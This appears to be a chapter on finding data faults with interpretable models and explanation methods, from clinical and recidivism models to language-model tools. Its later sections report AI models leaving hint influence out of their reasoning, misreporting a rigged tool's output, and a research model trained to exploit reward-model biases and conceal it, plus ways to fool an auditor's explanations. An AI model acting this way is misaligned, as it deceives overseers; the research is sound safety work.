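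If values are missing purely by chance, the patients with the missing-value code are a random sample, so the curve should be at zero, its average height, at that code. Chen and colleagues turned this into a statistical test and compared it with the standard one, Little's test. With 20% or 30% of values missing by chance, their test gave a false alarm 0.5% of the time, compared with 5.5% to 7% for Little's. When the gaps depended on other inputs, their test missed 11% to 12% of cases, while Little's missed none. An engineer looking for faults would probably accept the extra false alarms from Little's test to avoid missing faults.

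### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known fault found by reading a model is a rule that a history of asthma lowers the chance of dying from pneumonia. The computer scientist Rich Caruana describes it in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science. In the 1990s he helped train a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, as a guide to which ones needed a hospital bed. The team also trained a model made of rules on the same data. This model was less accurate than the network but easy to read, and it learned the asthma rule. The fault involved no missing values or typing errors.

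The doctors on the project thought the pattern was probably real. They consider asthma a serious risk factor, so hospitals had most likely admitted these patients immediately. In his slides *Transparent ML*, Caruana (2017) adds that asthmatics tend to seek care sooner and that aggressive treatment brought their risk below that of the general population.

So the model would have been unsafe for its purpose even if every record was correct. Suppose that pneumonia patients with asthma have a 20% risk of dying with ordinary care and 8% with intensive care, and that everyone else has a risk of 11%. If the hospitals gave all the asthmatics intensive care, the data would contain only the 8% risk for asthmatics and the 11% risk for everyone else. A hospital that used the model to send low-risk patients home would send the asthmatics home first.

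Caruana argues that the neural network had probably learned the same pattern, and that even if the team could remove it, they would not know what other bad patterns the network contained. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Koch and colleagues, 2015) later applied additive models to pneumonia risk, and the curves suggest what some of those patterns might be. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) reports that the readable model learned that asthma, a history of chest pain, a history of heart disease and an obstructed airway all lower risk. If doctors watch and treat patients with the other conditions more closely too, each pattern could mislead a hospital in the same way.

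The right repair depends on who will use the model. Caruana considers the unrepaired version a good model for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under the care they normally get. Doctors choosing a treatment need a different version. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining is risky, because related inputs such as an obstructed airway can take over part of its effect. Editing the asthma term after training doesn't change the other curves, but doctors have to use their judgement to choose the new value, because the existing data don't show what it should be. Caruana notes that collecting the right data would be unethical, presumably because doctors would have to withhold treatment.

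### Models that use the blanks directly

Imputation can bring back the problem of two models. McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Generalized Additive Models for Datasets with Missing Values*, give the example of software that fills in a missing $x_3$ with $x_1 + 2x_2$. The prediction then depends on

$$f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + f_3(x_1 + 2x_2)$$

and the last term is no longer a curve of one input. If the software uses a random forest to fill the gaps, the engineer has a readable model with a black box in front of it, and either could be at fault.

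Their alternative, M-GAM, does not fill the gaps. When $x_3$ is missing, its curve drops out, and the model adds a fixed amount $b_3$ and may adjust the other curves:

$$f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + b_3 + a_1(x_1) + a_2(x_2)$$

It can also use a different amount for each reason that a value is missing. Chen and colleagues give an example from American records of infant deaths. The infant's risk was slightly above average where the father had declined to state his education, and slightly below average where the area still used an older birth certificate without the question. A single code for "missing" would have mixed the two groups.

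With 23 inputs, M-GAM has 552 possible terms, including 23 indicators for blanks and $23 \times 22 = 506$ possible adjustments. That is too many for anyone to read, so M-GAM adds a penalty for every nonzero coefficient. On a set of credit records with 23 inputs, a version with 20 nonzero coefficients was more accurate than several alternatives with many more. Across four real datasets, no competing method did substantially better than M-GAM. M-GAM also ran at least ten times faster than methods that used advanced imputation.

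M-GAM's advantage was much larger when McTavish and colleagues removed values in a way that depended on the outcome. This setup favours their method because a missing value then carries information about the outcome. It also occurs in practice, since doctors often skip a test when a patient seems healthy. Imputing even the true test result would erase the evidence of the doctor's judgement.

Relying on blanks is also a weakness. If the hospital starts testing everyone, a blank no longer means that a doctor thought the patient was healthy, and the predictions may get worse. McTavish and colleagues warn that such changes are a particular danger in medicine. The engineer can at least see which blanks the model uses and watch those inputs for changes.

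### A rule list checked by hand

The shortest readable models allow a person to check a prediction in seconds. The three rules from the opening section, which Rudin compares with COMPAS, apply in order until one fits:

| Step | Condition | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man aged 18 to 20 | Arrest within two years |
| 2 | Aged 21 to 23, with 2 or 3 prior offences | Arrest within two years |
| 3 | More than 3 prior offences | Arrest within two years |
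| 4 | Anyone else | No arrest |

A 30-year-old man with 2 prior offences is too old for the first two rules and has too few offences for the third, so the model predicts no arrest. If a clerk types 12 instead of 2, the third rule applies and the prediction changes to arrest. The man can see which rule produced that prediction and which entry triggered it. He can also use his court file to prove that the correct number reverses the result, which Glenn Rodríguez could not do with his COMPAS score.

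The list also shows which errors are harmless. If the man really had 5 prior offences, typing 12 would not change the prediction. Close to a limit, however, an error of one can change it. Entering 4 offences instead of 3 would reverse the prediction for this man, and entering an age of 20 for a 21-year-old man with no record would reverse the prediction for him.

An algorithm called CORELS chose the rules. It searches for the list that minimises

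$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. On the data from Broward County, CORELS found the best possible list in under a minute and proved that it was the best. The proof helps with debugging because it rules out a failed search. Rudin points out that many algorithms only approximate the best model, so when accuracy is poor, it is hard to tell whether the search failed or the model's form is too restrictive.

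The proof doesn't show that the data are accurate, though. The list is the best fit to recorded arrests, so someone who reoffended without being caught counts as not having reoffended. A reader couldn't detect these errors from the three rules.

Rudin reports that the rules and COMPAS have similar rates of correct and false predictions in Broward County. The comparison slightly favors the rules because the algorithm learned them from Broward County data, whereas experts designed COMPAS without a standard learning algorithm. But it is still a strong argument against using a 137-question form when three entries predict about as well.

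### The New York power grid

Rudin began working on readable models because of a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included free-text trouble tickets, accounting records for cables going back to the 1890s, and reports from a new programme of manhole inspections. On a fixed version of these data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team improved the results significantly by reading the models and then reprocessing the data, because they corrected problems in the dataset and discovered that some of their assumptions about how the data arose were false. The most accurate models at the end were small and had meaningful inputs.

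If other projects are similar, the choice of algorithm matters less than the faults that a readable model helps people find. But Rudin gives no figure for the improvement and describes no second team that worked on the same data with a black box and explanations. Some of the gain may have come from spending more time on the data. In a later survey, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin and colleagues write that people who build a readable model invariably discover problems in the data, and that fixing them delays the release.

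### The data error remains

Replacing a black box with a readable model eliminates the explanation model as a possible source of error, but the readable model still learns from the same data. In the earlier example, where clinic B's wrong labels showed up as an effect of age, an additive model would learn a curve that rises with age and looks as reasonable as the black box's explanation.

It is also unclear whether an additive model's curves show more than a good explanation does. In the earlier experiment with missing ages, crowd workers recognised the fault about as often with SHAP (67%) as with an additive model (64%). Chen and colleagues found the faults in the hospital data by reading curves themselves, and did not test whether SHAP charts of a black box would have shown them the same dips.

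People can also misread a readable model. A data scientist in Kaur and colleagues' study, for example, thought the spike at age 38 made sense. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested on a much larger scale whether seeing how a model works helps people notice its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its output. The formula used either two inputs or eight, and all versions gave the same prediction for every apartment but one.

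The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 in each of these four groups and another 250 with no model. Participants saw ten ordinary apartments and then two odd ones, each with one bedroom. One had two bathrooms and the other, which the researchers had invented, had three. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms in the invented apartment raised its predicted price by $700,000.

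The formula showed why the prediction was wrong. Yet for the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who saw only the output. The difference was small enough that detecting it took a large sample, but it was unlikely to be chance ($p = 0.003$), and it appeared again in a second experiment with 750 people and lower prices. For the two-bathroom apartment, the two groups departed from the prediction by similar amounts, but those who saw the formula still made larger errors.

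People who saw the two-input formula were the best at predicting the model's prices, so they did understand it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra information distracted them from the apartment. Two further experiments support this. When participants priced every apartment before they saw the model, those who saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. When a message pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. An engineer can use both remedies by examining the case and writing down an expected output before looking at the model.

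The participants were members of the public trying to price apartments, and nobody had asked them to look for faults. The mistake also came from the form of the model rather than from bad data, because the model ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. An engineer reviewing the formula might well question $350,000 for a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment. The results still give reason to worry about larger models. The version that displayed eight inputs did worst on several measures, and an additive model of hospital data can easily have 50 curves, each with its own bumps. For models that large, automatic detectors and penalties on the number of terms are more realistic than asking someone to read every curve.

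### Whether a readable model is accurate enough

Companies often choose a black box because they expect better predictions. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that older readable models such as logistic regression are often significantly less accurate than boosted trees or neural networks. But in *Intelligible Machine Learning for HealthCare*, Caruana writes that additive models often match the accuracy of models with no limit on their complexity.

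Rudin goes further and calls the trade-off a myth for tables of meaningful inputs. One of her examples is a 2018 contest on credit data from FICO, the American credit-scoring company. The organisers asked for a black box with an explanation, but a readable additive model won one of the prizes, and she reports no difference in accuracy between the two kinds of model. She also argues that if many different models predict a dataset about equally well, the set of good models is large and probably includes a readable one. This is a good reason to look for one, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists for a particular dataset.

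Rudin and colleagues accept that very small models almost always lose some accuracy. In the comparison described in the opening section, the additive model's AUC was 0.017 lower than the black box's. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on the faults a readable model would expose. In the intensive care data, the dip at 323 would have improved the model's score in a test on held-out patients.

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that people don't need to read a model to trust it. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and a weak transparent model may deserve less trust than a strong black box. In Shen's view, users need to be able to run the model whenever they like and see how it behaves. This would have been enough to find the heart-rate fault, since an engineer who entered a heart rate of 80 into a black box would have seen the raised risk. But the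 engineer would have had to think of trying a value in the empty range, while the curve shows the whole range.

Images need a different kind of readable model, because a pixel means nothing on its own. Rudin describes neural networks that compare parts of a new image with parts of training images, called prototypes, and add up the similarities. A network might label a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training set. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they are built from, although they are harder to train.

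Prototypes could help with debugging, since an engineer would have a strong clue if a pneumonia network's prototype turned out to be a metal token. They still leave some guesswork, because the network calculates the similarities and a person has to work out what two patches have in common. Even Rudin writes only, in the caption for the sparrow, that one prototype "seems to consider" the abdomen and leg.

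Another approach is to split the task into parts that a person can check. Afnan, Rudin and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence to Select Embryos in In Vitro Fertilization*, discuss a system in which several neural networks each take a different measurement from pictures of an embryo. A specialist can compare each measurement with the picture and trace a wrong one to the network that produced it. They would consider recommending the system if a readable model, such as a points score, combined the measurements into the final prediction.

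The case for readable models is weaker for text. Rudin and colleagues suggest comparisons with earlier examples, or networks whose internal parts each represent a separate concept. But in their introduction, they cite only evidence from images for their claim that readable networks lose no accuracy.

### Explaining a readable model

In *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, Leblanc (2023) argues that readable models and explanations should work together. A model's formula does not show which training examples shaped it, or how a case would have to change to get a different prediction. Leblanc illustrates the first point with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that look very different when plotted but produce almost the same regression line.

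One of the four datasets illustrates a data error well. Ten of its eleven points lie almost exactly on a line with a slope of 0.35, and the eleventh is far above it. That single point raises the fitted slope to 0.50. This slope looks ordinary, so someone who reads only the formula has no reason to suspect a bad value. A plot of the data reveals the bad point immediately. When there are thousands of examples and many inputs, an influence function can reveal such points.

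Koh and Liang's diabetes study is an example with real records. Their model was readable, but the fault was not obvious from its weights until they traced a wrong prediction. A readable formula also makes other explanations easier to check. In the earlier case, where the age attribution changed sign, an engineer with the formula could have skipped the queries and gone straight to the background data.

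## Large language models and explanations that are themselves learned

An engineer who distrusts a bank's credit model can consider replacing it with an additive model or a short rule list. But no interpretable model writes code or answers questions about a court file as well as a large language model, so the explanation has to come from a second model or from the language model itself. LIME and SHAP are fixed, documented procedures, but explanations of language models often come from trained networks. Faults in those networks' own training data can distort the explanation even when the language model is working correctly.

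### Reasons that the model writes

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each new token depends on the context, which includes the question, any attached documents, results from tools such as calculators, and the text the model has written so far. Many recent models first write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, then give the user a shorter answer.

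Suppose a lawyer asks a language model for a risk assessment, and the attached court file lists 12 prior offences instead of 2. The model will probably rate the risk as high and cite the 12 offences. That may accurately describe how it reached the answer, but both the answer and the explanation rely on the wrong number. Rereading the explanation won't expose the mistake, so the lawyer has to compare the file with another record.

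Written reasons can also omit whatever changed the answer. Researchers usually measure this by adding a misleading hint to a multiple-choice question and checking the model's stated reasons when it switches to the hinted option. *Lie to Me* (2026) tried six types of hint on 12 models. Averaged over the types, the hints changed 20.2% of answers for the most resistant model, MiniMax-M2.5, and 44.6% for the least resistant, Qwen3.5-27B.

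*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer, and checked whether the text mentioned it:

| | Visible answer mentions the hint | Visible answer omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning omits it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

An engineer who read only the visible answers would have found no mention of the hint in 67% of these cases, compared with 12% for one who also read the reasoning. The 12% is probably too low, because the study searched for keywords. It could have counted a text as acknowledging the hint even if the text claimed to ignore it and the hint had changed the answer.

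Some researchers think such tests are too harsh on written reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, if the hint changes the reasoning and the reasoning then changes the answer. In one of its examples, the model skipped options it had considered when there was no hint and went straight to the hinted one. Let $P(h, r)$ be the probability of the hinted answer, where $h$ is 1 if the prompt contains the hint and 0 if not, and $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the reasoning written with and without it. One way to split the hint's effect is

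$$P(1, r_1) - P(0, r_0) = \bigl[P(1, r_1) - P(0, r_1)\bigr] + \bigl[P(0, r_1) - P(0, r_0)\bigr]$$

The first bracket is the hint's direct effect, and the second is its effect through the written reasoning. Suppose a hint raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.60, and pasting the hinted reasoning into a prompt without the hint gives 0.50. Then the written reasoning accounts for 0.40 of the 0.50 rise.

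This is a fair defence of the reasoning as an account of how the model reached its answer. It helps less with finding a bad document, since the document still isn't named in the text. An engineer could look for it by removing each document in turn and rerunning the question. To find where in the reasoning a hint acts, *Thought Branches* (2025) proposes restarting the model from different points and comparing the distributions of final answers. If the hinted answer becomes much more common after one sentence, the engineer can examine that step. If it becomes slightly more common with each sentence, the hint's effect is spread across the reasoning.

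A model can also give the right answer and misreport its source. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test in which a tool was rigged to return the wrong answer to a calculation, 492 instead of 491. The model reported that the tool had returned 491. An engineer who relied on this report would conclude that the tool was working, and would have to read the tool's log to find the fault.

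### When training affects the written reasoning

Written reasoning is useful evidence only if training has not taught the model to make it look good. If training rewards or penalises the reasoning itself, the model can learn to leave out whatever lowers its score. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) says that the company had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought.

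Mistakes in training broke that rule. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, an article from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, summarises Anthropic's disclosures. A technical error let the reward function see the written reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, earlier error had exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, near the end of training.

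Redwood Research estimates that checking 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of the inputs are faulty, the chance of seeing at least one is

$$1 - 0.92^{100} = 99.98\%$$

With 0.01% faulty, it is only 1%. Redwood Research also suggests an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in a finished episode and checks whether the reward changes. This checks for the fault directly, so nobody has to judge whether the reasoning sounds honest.

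It is unclear how much harm the errors did. A Redwood Research staff member guesses that they are not the main reason Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's. Training on the visible answers may have a larger effect, because the models do not sharply separate their answers from their reasoning. According to the article, Anthropic's risk report does not rely much on written reasoning.

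In a 2026 report on security incidents, Anthropic writes that Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. According to *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, a set of forum notes from the same year, Mythos Preview's outputs in one test departed from its written reasoning much more often than those of earlier models.

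### Second models fitted to internal activity

Engineers can also look inside the network. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, often thousands of them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite this list as a sum of a few patterns, called features, chosen from a large collection. Ideally each feature corresponds to something a person would recognise, such as text in Russian. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025), which applies the method to a network trained on neural recordings, uses this form:

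$$z = \text{TopK}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\bigr), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations and $b$ is a constant. The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives every feature a score, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the others to zero. The matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ then adds up the chosen features to rebuild the activations as $\hat{x}$. Training minimises the reconstruction error, $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$.

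The correct answer to the user's question does not appear in this formula, just as the true outcome does not appear in LIME's. If a false document has shaped the activations, a good autoencoder reproduces its effect. The features also describe only $\hat{x}$, so the difference $x - \hat{x}$ has no explanation. A common measure of the quality of the fit is the proportion of variance explained:

$$1 - \frac{E\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{E\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

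where $\bar{x}$ is the average list of activations. A high value does not rule out a missed fault. Suppose a fault changes the activations on one token in 10,000, and the squared size of the change equals the average variance. An autoencoder that misses the change completely but reproduces everything else still explains 99.99% of the variance.

If a concept never appears in the text used to fit an autoencoder, a feature for it would not reduce the reconstruction error, so fitting does not favor learning one. The features learned also depend on the random starting point. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, fitted autoencoders to the same network and data with different random seeds. In one comparison, on the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of about 131,000 features were shared between seeds. An engineer who finds no feature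 for a suspected fault could therefore find one by fitting a second autoencoder with a different seed.

In a replacement model, learned features take the place of parts of the network, so that an engineer can trace how one feature affects another. An attribution graph is a diagram of these effects. To make the replacement model's output exactly match the network's in a particular case, engineers add back the part of the activations that the features don't explain. The outputs then match even if the features explain little of what the network did.

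Anthropic used an attribution graph to investigate the model's answer in the rigged calculator case. The graph showed two competing influences: an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result, and a stronger "ends in 91" feature from an answer the model had worked out while reading the question. Features related to deception became active only after the model had written 491. Anthropic concluded that the model had not misreported the result in order to deceive, although it detected the discrepancy afterwards.

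### The test on random networks

A language model with random weights has learned nothing from training data. If an explanation method gives equally good results for a random network and a trained one, those results are weak evidence that the method has found anything the trained network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared random and trained versions of language models from the Pythia family with between 70 million and about 7 billion parameters. In a similar earlier test, researchers reset the weights of an image classifier and found that some heat maps hardly changed.

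The researchers fitted autoencoders to the trained models and to several randomised versions. Another language model then wrote a description of each feature from examples of text that activated it. To score a description, the researchers marked words in new passages, asked the language model which passages had the right words marked, and calculated an AUC from its answers.

The trained and randomised versions of the largest model had similar scores. Descriptions did no better than chance in a control that replaced each word's input with new random numbers every time the word appeared. This suggests that much of what the scores measure comes from the text itself. In a randomised network, a word still has the same input each time it appears, so a feature that responds to one word is easy to find and describe.

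The features did differ in how abstract they were. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of the activity that falls on token $t$, the spread is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that responds only to the word "portable" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight words has 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if those layers represented more abstract ideas, but stayed low in the randomised models. High entropy alone does not show that a feature is abstract, though, because the control with fresh random numbers also had high entropy.

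The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the usual scores than against sparse autoencoders themselves. The gap between trained and random networks was also wider for the smallest models, and Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has since examined whether the method beats random baselines. An engineer can run the same control by repeating an analysis on a network with random weights.

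### Descriptions made from examples

The descriptions that Heap and colleagues scored depend on a collection of examples. A feature might respond to patient notes from any clinic, but if the collection's only patient notes come from clinic B, the description will probably be "clinic B". The engineer could then spend days looking for a fault in that clinic's records.

Noise in the examples can change a description too. The main evidence is now part of the method's history, because it comes from image networks and tools of 2023. Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, tested two methods of describing single neurons, the basic units of a network. Network Dissection compares the areas of the images that activate a neuron most strongly with areas that people have labelled, such as "bus" or "bed". If $M$ is the activated area and $L$ is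 the labelled area, it chooses the label with the largest overlap,

$$\frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}$$

added up over all the images. The other method, MILAN, uses trained networks to write a description of the images that activate the neuron most.

The researchers added random noise to the example images and left the network's weights alone. The images looked the same to a person. These are the percentages of descriptions that changed in the deepest convolutional layer of a network for recognising scenes:

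| Standard deviation of the noise | Network Dissection | MILAN |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 18.4% |
| 0.02 | 6.1% | 28.7% |
| 0.05 | 17.6% | 41.8% |

The often-quoted figure of 28% therefore applies to MILAN, and Network Dissection was much steadier at the same noise level. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers counted changes. Network Dissection picks from a fixed list of labels, while MILAN writes free text, whose wording can change more than its meaning. The researchers counted a description as changed if an automatic similarity score fell below a cut-off, which they set by judging 500 pairs of descriptions by hand. In another of their tests, a change from "plants" to "green grass" counted as a new description.

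Deliberate changes had a larger effect. The researchers altered fewer than 10% of the images very slightly, which changed more than 80% of Network Dissection's labels in the deeper layers. They could change a neuron's label from "bus" to "bed" without changing the neuron itself. Someone who wanted to hide a fault from an auditor could do the same if the auditor accepted their example images.

### Descriptions written straight from the activations

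A newer method does not need a fresh set of examples for each description. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, a paper from Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two networks together. The first receives the activations for one token and writes a short description of them. The second is trained to rebuild the activations from this description alone. Training rewards descriptions that let the second network rebuild the activations accurately. The trained systems explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

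An engineer now has three large networks to troubleshoot. The two new ones start as copies of the language model under investigation. Their training starts with summaries that another model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote when prompted to imagine what a language model would be processing at a given point in a text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The rest of the training uses mostly general text.

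The descriptions often contain false statements. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage did not mention. During training, the reconstruction of the activations improved, but the rate of false statements stayed roughly constant. Statements about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and statements that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers could check only statements about the text, not those about the model's internal reasoning, which engineers need most.

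The tool can also miss things. In one test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but this suspicion appeared less often in the descriptions than in the model's own text. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens from responses of several thousand, which explains some of the misses, but the suspicion was also absent from descriptions of tokens right beside the place where the model wrote it.

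One way to test a description is to edit it and see whether the model's behaviour changes. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but included a line of code in the prompt indicating that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random change. This is evidence that the descriptions had captured something that affected the answer. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment did not seem to work on the public version of the model.

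### Tracing faults to the training data

These tools have helped find real data faults. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. When one user wrote about drinking vodka at three in the morning, the model replied in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker writing in English. In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the reply long before the model used it.

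This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that some training examples paired questions translated into English with answers left in the original language. They later found such examples.

Other evidence supported the diagnosis. A sparse autoencoder feature for Russia also became active before "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The faulty examples are the strongest evidence, because anyone with access can read them without trusting an explanation. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, says these examples caused the behaviour. Researchers could test that claim directly by retraining the model without them and checking whether the language switching stopped.

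A wrong label on one geometry problem led the training system to reward the answer 48 instead of 24. Opus 4.6 correctly worked out that $-\tfrac{1}{2}S = -12$ gives $S = 24$, but it kept writing 48 as the final answer, and at one point wrote, "I keep writing 48 by accident." An attribution graph traced the answer to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model was reading the question. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the model had memorised the wrong answer.

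The written reasoning helped here because it contradicted the answer, so a person could see the fault without any special tool. Comparing the label with the correct solution confirmed the fault. Wrong labels that follow a pattern, like those from clinic B, might not produce this contradiction, because the model could learn reasons that fit them.

Planted faults provide a stricter test. Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the networks that score answers during training. One was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

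Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested an automated investigator, a program based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, on this case with different sets of tools. The investigator succeeded if its report showed that the model had learned about these biases as a documented phenomenon. With the written descriptions, it could succeed without access to the training data. In a typical success, the investigator got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models.

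Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. Their features picked out individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. The researchers had fitted the autoencoder to general text that did not include the invented documents. In an earlier study by Bricken and colleagues, investigators succeeded with an autoencoder fitted to the faulty model's training data, which included those documents, and failed with one fitted to data without them.

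The written descriptions succeeded, but the networks that produced them began as copies of the faulty model and had already learned from the invented documents. They might have drawn on that knowledge as well as on the activations. Giving the same tool activations from a sound model would show how often it raised a false alarm. Descriptions taken from a later layer did not mention reward models, so an engineer who chose that layer would have missed the connection. The researchers used another language model to grade the reports, after checking its judgements against 22 reports they had graded by hand.

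Direct access to the right data was still very effective. When the investigator could search only the data from the first stage of training, it often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately. The written descriptions did not help in that condition. The investigator did worse when it could search the data from every stage, because it expected the fault to come from the later stages and spent most of its time looking there.
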